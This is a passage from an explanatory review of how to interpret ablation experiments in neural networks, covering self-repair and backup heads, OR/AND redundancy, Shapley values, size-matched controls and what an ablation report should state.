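A small rescaling can offset much of the loss because it applies to the whole logit. With a logit of 15, a ΔDE of −0.5 and a ratio of 1.02, the change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2 percent rescaling offsets more than half the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect, though they treat this figure as rough. The ratio also depends on the ablation method. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, the ratio was above 1 in 91 percent of cases when the ablation used resampled values and in every case when it used zeros.

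They also found individual neurons that counteract a head's effect, and do so less when the head is ablated. In a Llama-7B layer of 11,008 neurons, the strongest such neuron often made up for at least a tenth of a head's direct effect. But different neurons did this on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16 percent of the tokens they examined. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

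Rushing and Nanda suggest that a model has backups it never needs in normal use because several heads can do the same task, and the first one to do it also signals that the task is done. Without that head, the signal is missing and a later head does the task. As evidence, they found that the backup name movers began copying names when given the running total that the name movers normally receive. But later layers did not seem to compensate for the loss of heads that do some basic jobs, such as keeping track of the previous token, so the idea can't cover every component.

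### Finding backups with a second ablation

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) re-examined the name movers in GPT-2 Small in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing all three lowered the margin between the two names only from 2.57 to 2.29. The combined direct contribution of the eight known backups, already 0.57 before the ablation, rose to 1.68.

Their method, conditional co-ablation, finds backups without knowing them in advance:

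1. Ablate a candidate head in the intact model and measure how much the output changes.
2. Remove the primary components, here the name movers, and measure the effect of ablating the same candidate again.
3. Subtract the first effect from the second, and rank the candidates by the result.

In the table of A and B, ablating the backup changes the logit by 0 when A is present and by 3 when A is removed, so the effect grows by 3. For pooling, the effect is 3 in both cases, so the growth is 0. For the opponent, the effect shrinks from 3 to 0, so the growth is −3. The real score uses squared changes across all tokens and gives more weight to tokens that were likely in the intact model.

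The method ranked a known backup above another head 94.1 percent of the time, compared with 66.5 percent for the best score computed from the intact model alone. Gong and colleagues prove that such scores can fail completely. While A is active, a backup that computes ReLU(3*s* − A) outputs zero and ablating it changes nothing, so these scores can't distinguish it from a unit that never responds to anything. The 94.1 percent result was specific to removing the name movers. When they removed other groups of three heads that did similar damage, the accuracy of the ranking fell to 40 percent, which is worse than chance.

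A larger effect after the first ablation doesn't prove that a component changed its output, because a threshold can produce the same result. This happens in the bar detector, where neither edge channel responds to the loss of the other.

Gong and colleagues therefore ran a second test. With the name movers removed, they froze the known backups at the outputs they had in the intact model. The margin fell by a further 0.57. It would not have changed if the backups had only been pooled passively, because they would already have had those outputs. Freezing the eight heads that their method ranked highest lowered the margin by 0.90, while freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 ± 0.37. This is good evidence that the backups' change in output helps preserve the behaviour.

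Rescaling does not explain the ranking either. With the normalisation divisors held at their values from the intact network, the known backups kept about 80 percent of their growth, and the method's score rose from 94.1 to 98.3 percent.

The evidence outside this one circuit is weaker. The method's ranking correlated positively with measured repair in 11 of 12 other tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123. In eight other models, the heads it selected were better than random heads at restoring the missing part of a circuit, but they beat the next most strongly matching heads of the same type in only five.

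### Opposition before any ablation

It should be possible to distinguish a backup that switches on after damage from a component whose output always depended on the ablated one, but not with a single ablation, which compares only two states of the network. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) instead varied the upstream signal in steps.

They used four instruction-tuned language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judged whether statements were true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. If *a* is a core neuron's activation on a statement and *a*′ its activation on the partner, replacing it with a value *v* gives a dose of

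λ = 2(*m* − *v*)/(*a*′ − *a*)

where *m* is the midpoint between *a* and *a*′. A dose of 1 leaves the signal intact, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 reverses it. Suppose the activation is 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Replacing 5 with 3 gives a dose of 0, but replacing it with zero gives −1.5. Zeroing this neuron therefore sends a stronger "false" signal than a real false statement does, which is the kind of damage Li and Janson call spoofing.

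At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much various later directions contributed to the right verdict. To do this, they replaced a direction's activation with its value on the partner statement, under the matching dose, and recorded how far the margin for the right verdict fell. The contributions approximately followed a straight line:

*E*(λ) = own + γλ

The first term, own, is the direction's contribution when the core carries no information about the verdict. The slope γ is how much that contribution changes per unit of core signal. Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, so they counteracted the core's signal, and positive for the other 16, which reinforced it.

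A direction with own = 1 and γ = −2 contributes −1 in the intact model, +1 when the core's signal is gone and +3 when the signal is reversed. These values lie on one line because the direction subtracts twice the core's signal from 1 in every case. An experimenter who compared only the intact and ablated models would see the direction switch from opposing the right verdict to supporting it, and might mistakenly conclude that it had reacted to the damage.

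Several findings suggest that this opposition exists before any ablation. Some of the directions already worked against the right verdict in the intact model. Their responses were also gradual, whereas a component that switches on at a certain level of damage would produce a flat stretch followed by a rise. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a typical error of 9 percent of each direction's range. The weights alone also partly predicted how steep the slopes were. Slopes tended to be steeper for directions whose input weights more closely matched the core's output weights, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models.

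This is stronger evidence against a sudden switch than for a general law. Almost any smooth response looks straight over a short enough range, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't rule out other smooth curves. Comparing the weights predicts the size of the slope but not its sign, so it doesn't show whether a direction opposes the core or reinforces it.

The equation shows that backups and opponents can be the same kind of component. With own = 3 and γ = −3, a direction's contribution goes from 0 to 3 when the core's signal disappears, so it looks like a backup. With own = 0 and γ = −3, the contribution goes from −3 to 0, so it looks like an opponent that has stopped opposing. Only the first replaces the missing signal, because its contribution at a dose of 0 can't come from the core.

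Results from GPT-2 Small are consistent with this. Seven of the ten name-copying circuit heads that the intervention could reach followed the line, and all seven opposed the signal. Gong and colleagues likewise found that removing more of the name movers increased the backups' response.

In the main experiments, Ahmad and colleagues tested only one task and read the verdict at a single token. They picked directions whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so 52 to 16 is not an estimate of how common opposition is in the whole network. The response is also linear only for doses between −1 and 1, and it levels off beyond −1. Zeroing a neuron can produce a dose outside that range, such as the −1.5 in the example.

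Normalisation explained at most 4.5 percent of the response in the cases checked. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's much higher estimate, because deleting a head often shortens the residual stream vector, while reversing a signal may not.

### Corrections in ordinary forward passes

Components also often oppose each other in intact networks. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the running total in seven families of language models. In five of them, adjacent layers partly cancelled each other, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. At that similarity, if two adjacent layers each add a vector of length 10, the second cancels 2 units of the first.

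In Llama 3.1 8B, the next layer's calculated response to small changes in its input was uneven. Among the directions along which the earlier layer's output was strongest, the next layer cancelled many almost completely and reinforced others. Ablating a direction that the next layer would have cancelled anyway may therefore have little effect on the model's output, even if no backup exists.

Patrawala and colleagues tested whether the later layer responds to the earlier one by scaling the earlier layer's output up or down before the next layer received it. The later layer's opposition to that output grew and shrank almost in proportion. When they removed the output entirely, some layers, mostly early ones, instead added activity in the direction of the missing output. A layer that normally corrects its predecessor can therefore resemble a backup after an ablation. They caution that removing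 the whole output puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that this response may have a different cause from the correction.

Training produces these corrections. In OLMo 7B, they were absent 5 percent of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21 percent. But GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't show the pattern, so GPT-2's backup heads can't depend on correction between whole adjacent layers. Patrawala and colleagues also cite a study of vision transformers that found positive similarity between layers, so image networks, convolutional or otherwise, may not correct themselves in this way.

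### Measuring the spared components

Recovery over successive layers can look like self-repair even when no later layer has changed its response to the ablation. In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) studied six transformers that make predictions from tables of data. They skipped one layer at a time and used a separately trained decoder to read out a prediction after each later layer. When they skipped a middle or late layer, performance often dropped and then recovered, which they interpret as self-repair. The damage from skipping the first layer generally persisted.

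Passive pooling across layers could produce the same drop and recovery. Suppose six layers each add 1 to a total, even when another layer is removed, and the prediction is right when the total is above 3. The intact model is right from the fourth layer on. Without the third layer, the total is only 3 after the fourth layer, so the prediction is wrong, but it reaches 4 after the fifth and the prediction is right again.

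An experimenter can separate pooling from compensation by recording what each spared component contributes before and after the ablation, on the same inputs. Under passive pooling, these contributions don't change. A backup's contribution rises, an opponent's negative contribution moves towards zero, and rescaling changes only the divisor. In GPT-2 Small, ranking heads by the change in their direct effect put known backups above other heads 97.1 percent of the time, slightly better than conditional co-ablation. This ranking method requires knowing which logits matter, and it is similar to how Wang and colleagues originally found the backups.

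To measure how much each change matters, the experimenter can freeze every later component and the divisor at their intact values. Any performance that remains after the ablation is then due to passive pooling. Unfreezing the attention heads, the MLPs and the divisor in turn shows how much each adds.

This procedure needs adjusting for a convolutional network without skip connections, such as the CoinRun agent's, because the ablated channel reaches the output only through later layers, and freezing all of them would cancel the ablation. The other 31 channels of the edited layer can't change on a given frame because they don't take the buzzsaw channel as input. The first channels that can change are in the next layer, where those with a positive weight on the buzzsaw channel lose input and those with a negative weight gain it. If some of the channels that gain input also make the agent more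 likely to jump, part of its remaining skill comes from released opposition. The CoinRun researchers' collision counts can't distinguish this from passive pooling, but recording the next layer on the same frames with and without the edit could.

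## What an ablation result can and cannot show

If an agent plays as well as before after an experimenter silences one channel, the score alone can't show why. Several channels may carry the information together, another channel may have taken over, a channel that normally counteracts the silenced one may have become less active, or the test levels may not have required the information.

Hu and colleagues argue that interpretability research needs explicit rules for inferring mechanisms from such measurements. They treat even the choice of what to study, such as a unit or a circuit, as a hypothesis that could be wrong. The researcher then asks whether the network uses the information found there, what the component does with it, how the components depend on one another, and what stays the same in other networks. Every answer depends on the method of measurement. Researchers commonly draw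 four inferences from ablations without answering all of these questions.

### "No effect, so the unit does not carry the feature"

An ablation alone cannot show whether a unit carries a feature. An experimenter can determine that by comparing the unit's activations on inputs with and without the feature. The rising-edge channel in the bar detector reaches 2 for a bar and 0 for a blank strip, so it carries the feature whether or not the agent still jumps when the channel is silenced.

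### "No effect, so the network does not use it"

If silencing a unit doesn't hurt performance, this shows at most that the unit wasn't necessary on the tested inputs while the rest of the network was intact. To conclude that the feature wasn't necessary, the experimenter must also show that later layers could no longer read it from anywhere else, and that using it would have helped on the test.

A small experiment can also miss a real effect. Suppose an agent fails 4 of 1,000 levels before an ablation and 6 of 1,000 afterwards. The 95 percent interval for the change in failure rate runs from about −0.4 to +0.8 percentage points, so the data are compatible with the rate having tripled.

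A unit can affect a later layer without affecting the output. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. The boulder made him duck, and ducking saved him, but he would also have survived without the boulder.

Mueller found a similar gap in a circuit that helps the language model Pythia-70M continue numbered lists. The original analysis kept only the features that affected the model's prediction. It included a feature in layer 3 for "the next item in a sequence", but nothing that fed into it. Mueller then measured effects on that feature instead of on the prediction, and found detectors for particular numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences in the earlier layers.

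### OR and AND circuits

Removing one unit at a time can be misleading, as an example with two units, A and B, shows. When both are on, the output is 1. An OR circuit needs at least one of them on to produce that output, an AND circuit needs both, and an adder gets half its output from each.

| | OR | AND | Adder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with A removed | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Output with B removed | 1 | 0 | ½ |
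| Output with both removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction term | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each unit | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The interaction term is the damage from removing both units together minus the sum of the damages from removing each one alone. For the OR circuit this is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1, and for the AND circuit it is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses these circuits to explain why automated searches miss some of the connections behind a task. Most searches remove connections from a working network and keep those whose removal changes the output. This method finds every input of an AND but can't find every input of an OR. The opposite search starts with a network running on an altered input and restores the original activity one connection at a time. Restoring A alone turns an OR on but leaves an AND off, so this search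 finds every input of an OR but misses inputs of an AND.

Chen and colleagues ran both searches on GPT-2 Small. They classified a connection as part of an OR if only restoration found it, as part of an AND if only removal found it, and as part of an adder if both did. They then removed one or two connections into the same component:

- For ORs, removing one connection had little effect.
- For ANDs, removing one did about as much damage as removing two.
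- For adders, removing two did much more damage than removing one.

Removing single connections partly repeats the test that sorted them, so the comparison with pairs is stronger evidence. In the name-completion task, the connections in an OR almost always came from components with the same function, while those in an AND typically came from components with different functions. The method takes little compute because it needs only two searches, but the sorting depends on how many connections each search keeps. If the removal search keeps many more than the other, some adders will look like ANDs.

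Pooling with a threshold can cause both searches to miss a channel that contributes. In the bar detector, removing one edge channel leaves a sum of 1, so the agent still jumps. Restoring only that channel gives 2 − 3 = −1, so the agent still doesn't jump. The channel supplies a third of the input, and its contribution can be seen by measuring the sum, which changes by 2 in each test.

### Why averaged importance scores hide the difference

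The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, is a popular way to score units by their effects in many combinations. To calculate it, one adds the units to the network one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much the output changes when each unit joins. In an OR of two units, the first to join raises the output by 1 and the second changes nothing, while in an AND only the second raises it. Each unit comes first in half of the orders, so it scores ½ in both circuits.

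*InstaSHAP* (2025) gives the general reason, which is that Shapley values divide each interaction equally among its members. If A and B are 1 when on and 0 when off, an AND is the product AB, so when both are on, each unit gets 1/2. An OR is A + B − AB, so each unit gets 1 minus half of the overlap, which is also 1/2. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) likewise notes that individual Shapley values can't show whether units are redundant or work only together.

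The interaction term can show redundancy, but papers define it with opposite signs. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) calculates it from the output of each combination rather than the damage from each removal. An OR then has a value of −1 and an AND has a value of +1, so a negative value means redundancy in that paper.

Mixing up the two patterns can reverse a conclusion. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* interprets joint effects smaller than the sum of the individual effects as redundancy. It also concludes that its model has no gates that need several features at once, because only 7 of 5,000 joint effects were larger than the sum. But a gate that needs three features would produce joint damage of only a third of the sum. A three-way adder would produce damage equal to the sum, and an OR would produce damage larger than the sum. The paper's average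 ratio for features from the same pathway is 0.59, which lies between the values for the gate that needs all three features and the adder.

### Overdetermination

The OR circuit is an example of what philosophers call overdetermination. In David Lewis's counterfactual theory of causation, an event depends on a cause if it would not have happened without it. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so its breaking depends on neither throw.

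Mueller argues that single ablations have this problem too, because they miss redundant components. If networks store some kinds of feature more redundantly than others, single ablations will systematically miss those kinds. Backup components are a variation that philosophers call preemption, as when Suzy's rock breaks a bottle that Billy's would have broken only if hers had missed. Preemption is easier to detect, because an experimenter can remove the component already found and search again, as in conditional co-ablation.

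Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure how close an outcome is to depending on a given cause. They define a cause's degree of responsibility as

1/(*N* + 1)

where *N* is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on it. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five voters have to switch before one more switch changes the winner, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. In an OR, removing B makes the output depend on A, so A's responsibility is ½. In an AND, the output already depends on A, so its responsibility is 1. This measure therefore separates the two circuits that Shapley values make look the same. In the network of ten equal units with a threshold of 0.5, ignoring noise, an experimenter would have to silence four other units before any one unit became decisive, so each has a responsibility of 1/5.

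It is uncertain how often several components of a trained network simultaneously overdetermine an output. Mueller points out that effects in neural networks are often additive, so each component makes a measurable difference. In 2024, Mueller knew of no demonstration of such overdetermination in a large language model. Shilov and colleagues later found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that come close to an example, since removing any one of them barely changes the prediction.

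### "Large effect, so the feature is located there"

A component can be necessary for a behaviour without being specific to it. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) describes how Jonas and Kording disabled every transistor in a simulated microprocessor, one at a time, and checked which video games would still start. Disabling certain transistors stopped specific games. But those transistors perform simple operations that aren't specific to any game, so it would be a mistake to call them "the transistors for this game".

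Fakhar and Hilgetag found an even more misleading case in a network of 19 neurons that played the arcade game Space Invaders. The network scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play. When they cut its connections one at a time, cutting one neuron's connection to itself did the most damage. Yet silencing that neuron, which removes all 11 of its connections, had almost no effect.

When active, the neuron made the agent do nothing. One input excited the neuron, and its connection to itself inhibited it. When the experimenters cut this self-connection, the neuron became too active and the agent froze. When they also cut the input, the agent played normally again. The large effect had led them to a connection that prevented one bad action, but the agent's skill at playing lay elsewhere.

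This pair of connections has a negative interaction term, like an AND, because cutting both does less damage than the sum of the damage from cutting each alone. But in an AND, cutting both does as much damage as cutting one, and here cutting both was nearly harmless. The interaction term can't distinguish these cases, so researchers should also publish the results of each ablation.

Suddenly removing a component can also disrupt parts of the system that could work well without it. Hu and colleagues cite experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing a brain region disrupted singing immediately, while permanently destroying it impaired singing only temporarily. They attribute the immediate damage to disruption of downstream circuits. Ablation in a frozen network always resembles the sudden silencing, because the later layers cannot adjust.

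### Zero, mean and resampled values

How far an ablation moves a unit from its normal activity depends on the replacement value. If the unit's activation has a mean of μ and a variance of σ² over the test inputs, the average squared change is:

| Replacement | Average squared change | Typical change if μ = 3 and σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | μ² + σ² | 3.2 |
| Mean | σ² | 1 |
| Value from another random input | 2σ² | 1.4 |

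Mean ablation makes the smallest change, but it can still create a state that never occurs naturally. Mueller cites the example of two neurons whose joint activity always lies on a circle. Their mean activity is the centre of the circle, which no input produces.

Resampling replaces a component's values with those it has on another real input. These values may conflict with the information in the rest of the layer, which still comes from the original input. The change is also about 1.4 times as large as with mean ablation, because both the original value and its replacement vary across inputs.

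Replacing the channel's value with zero makes the largest change in this example, though zero is an ordinary value for a channel that is usually silent. Every replacement disturbs the network, so the experimenter needs to know how much damage a disturbance of the same size does by itself.

### Size-matched controls

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, measured this for whole blocks of an image classifier. MambaVision combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which scan the image patches in sequence while updating an internal state. Each block adds its output to a running total, as in a transformer. Replacing a block's output *x* with its average *x̄* therefore adds

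Δ = *x̄* − *x*

to the total. The control adds the same numbers but shuffles them among the channels. If Δ is (3, −1, 0), the control might add (0, 3, −1). This disturbance has the same size and enters at the same place, but it no longer matches what the block computed. If the real ablation does more damage than the control, the extra damage depends on the block's content.

The test used 50,000 images, with ten shuffles per block. For comparison, it included two transformers without Mamba blocks, Swin-T and DeiT-Small. The last column is 0 if the control reproduces the damage of every block, and 1 if the differences between real and control damage are as large as the damage itself.

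| Model | Average accuracy lost per block | Blocks where real and control damage clearly differ | Difference relative to damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 points | 1 of 12 | 0.20 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 points | 8 of 12 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 points | 7 of 12 | 0.91 |

In MambaVision-T, the most damaging single-block ablation lowered accuracy by 1.13 points, while the shuffled control lowered it by 1.29. The block's high score therefore mostly reflects how sensitive the network is to disturbance at that position, although a conventional analysis would call it the most important block. The differences in this model are small partly because ablating any one block does little damage. Relative to that damage, MambaVision's result is similar to Swin-T's.

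The blocks still carried content that ablating them one at a time had not revealed. Removing all six attention blocks lowered accuracy by 20.58 points, about seven times the sum of their separate effects. The control used the same shuffle for every block in a stage, so disturbances that normally push in the same direction still did, and it lowered accuracy by only 7.81 points. For the six Mamba blocks, the ablation lowered accuracy by 3.90 points and the control by 1.80.

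Ablating two blocks together can do more damage than ablating them separately because the two disturbances add up, even if neither block can replace the other. Four pairs of blocks showed a large positive interaction of this kind, which looks like an OR, where either block is enough. For three of those pairs, the aligned control produced almost as much extra damage.

The control matches the size of the disturbance but not its direction, so damage that looks specific to a block's content may partly reflect a direction that the later layers are sensitive to in general. Shuffling can also be too damaging, because it moves large changes into channels that normally vary little. In DeiT-Small's first layer, shuffling caused a drop of 10.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the real ablation. Kousar and Zia therefore added a second control that keeps every change in its own channel but flips the signs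 of some. In MambaVision-T, this second control led to the same conclusion.

When only one unit is silenced, shuffling moves the whole change to another unit. In CoinRun, the control would take the buzzsaw channel's activation at each position and subtract it from another channel's activation at the same position. The fairest choice would be a channel that is active in the same places, because subtracting from an inactive channel would produce negative values, which later layers never receive after a ReLU.

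### "The unit is off, so the model has lost the ability"

An ablation result shows that a network has lost its ability to use a feature if performance falls as low as it does when the feature is missing from the input. By that test, the edited CoinRun agent had not lost the ability to avoid buzzsaws, since it did much better than an agent facing invisible buzzsaws.

Even if performance falls to that level, the result applies only to the frozen network on the tested inputs. Meyes and colleagues restored most of a damaged classifier's accuracy with one pass through the training images, and Samanta and colleagues partly restored a suppressed output by changing one constant. In both cases, much of what the network needed had survived, despite its poor test performance.

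### What stronger tests cost

Ablating groups of units is the most direct way to find redundancy. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to remember a planned movement during a delay. When researchers briefly silenced one side of a brain region, its activity soon returned to the normal pattern. When they silenced both sides, activity did not recover before the delay ended. These results suggest that either side can maintain the plan and help restore it in the other.

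A layer of 32 channels has 496 pairs and about 4.3 billion possible combinations to test. A layer of 512 channels has 130,816 pairs, and silencing every pair would still miss a feature that survives as long as any one of three channels is intact. Researchers therefore have to use other evidence, such as similar activity, to choose which channels to silence together, or add one unit at a time to a growing group. Removing a direction avoids this search, but it can activate a dormant pathway and make a feature seem present when it isn't.

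Nam and colleagues consider every possible mask, which keeps some units and sets the rest to zero. If the network succeeds with probability *p* under a mask, they give the mask a weight of *p*/(1 − *p*). They then calculate the weighted fraction of masks that keep each unit. A unit needed for the task is nearly always kept, one that interferes is nearly always set to zero, and one that makes no difference is kept about half the time.

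Suppose the OR and AND circuits succeed 95 percent of the time when their output is on and 50 percent when it is off. A mask then has a weight of 19 if it leaves the output on and 1 if it turns the output off. In the OR, three masks have a weight of 19 and one has a weight of 1, so A is on in 38/58 of the total weight, or 66 percent. In the AND, only one mask has a weight of 19, and A is on in 20/22, or 91 percent. The masks also show how the units depend on each other. In the OR, A is on 95 percent of the time when B is off and 50 percent when B is on. In the AND, the figures are reversed.

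The exact calculation took nearly 100 GPU-hours for a layer of 24 units and 36 tasks. Each additional unit doubles the number of masks, so 32 units would take about 25,000 GPU-hours if the time per mask stayed the same. Training another network to generate successful masks took about 1 percent as much computing time but produced small, statistically detectable errors.

On average, knowing the whole mask reduced uncertainty about which task the network was doing by 82.6 percent, while knowing whether one unit was on reduced it by about 4.2 percent. This gap is not strong evidence of OR or AND circuits, because 24 separate contributions of 4.2 percent would add up to more than 82.6 percent. Nam and colleagues found few complex dependencies between the units in this small network.

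Refitting a decoder takes much less computation, although it tests only whether the units carry information about the feature. The experimenter can record the layer's activations once and fit new decoders to any subset of units, but needs labelled examples of the feature.

Removing the feature from the input gives a baseline for judging the size of the ablation's effect, but this is harder with photographs than with games. Painting over a bed leaves the rest of the bedroom as evidence that a bed was there, and the painted area may itself cause errors.

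### Why single-unit ablation is still useful

Ablating the channels of a 512-channel layer one at a time takes only 512 ablations, and controls add little computing time. Kousar and Zia ran the real ablation and six controls on one block of MambaVision-T, using 50,000 images, in 14 minutes on modest hardware. At that rate, all 12 blocks would take less than three hours.

A positive result can also be more informative than a null result. When Zhou and colleagues silenced one channel, accuracy on waterfalls fell by 50 points, so the other channels clearly did not make up for the loss on many of those images. If a disturbance of the same size elsewhere in the layer did much less damage, and accuracy on other classes hardly changed, we could conclude that the channel's activity helps the network recognise waterfalls. Other channels might also carry the information, but we could rule out a backup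 that fully compensates for losing this one.

Sometimes an experimenter only needs to know the effect of removing a unit. For example, an engineer who wants to shrink a network can delete a unit if removing it doesn't hurt performance, whether the unit is redundant or useless. The engineer has to retest the remaining units after each deletion, though, because when either of two units is enough to produce a result, deleting one makes the other necessary.

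### What a report of an ablation should state

Kousar and Zia end with a checklist for ablating blocks. Adapted to units and features, a report needs to include:

- **The intervention.** Which units the experimenter changed, at which positions and time steps, and to what value. For mean ablation, this includes the inputs behind the average. When Kousar and Zia tested larger images, using averages from the smaller ones hid a difference of 0.23 points between real and control damage.
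- **The claim.** Whether the unit is silent, the information is gone from the layer, later layers no longer use it, or behaviour has changed.
- **The scale.** Performance before the ablation, after it, and with the feature removed from the input, with separate results for inputs that do and don't contain the feature.
- **A continuous measure as well as the final behaviour.** This could be the sum that enters a threshold or the probability of the right answer. The two can disagree. Ablating one MambaVision block lowered accuracy but raised the average probability of the right class.
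- **Several controls.** In one Swin-T block, a single shuffle suggested that the real ablation did 1.65 points more damage than the control. With ten shuffles, the difference was 0.32.
- **The precision of a null result.** Kousar and Zia set a margin of 0.10 points in either direction after a pilot run and before the main runs. For MambaVision-T, the 90 percent interval for the average difference between real and control damage was −0.044 to +0.016 points, well inside that margin.
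- **Joint ablations.** Which groups the experimenter tested, how they chose them, the result for each combination, and the sign convention of any interaction term.
- **The decoder, if the claim is about information.** Its type, its accuracy before and after the ablation, its accuracy with shuffled labels, and the performance of the frozen network on the same inputs.
- **The number of trained networks.** Kousar and Zia had only one trained copy of each model size, so they could not measure how much their results would vary between training runs.
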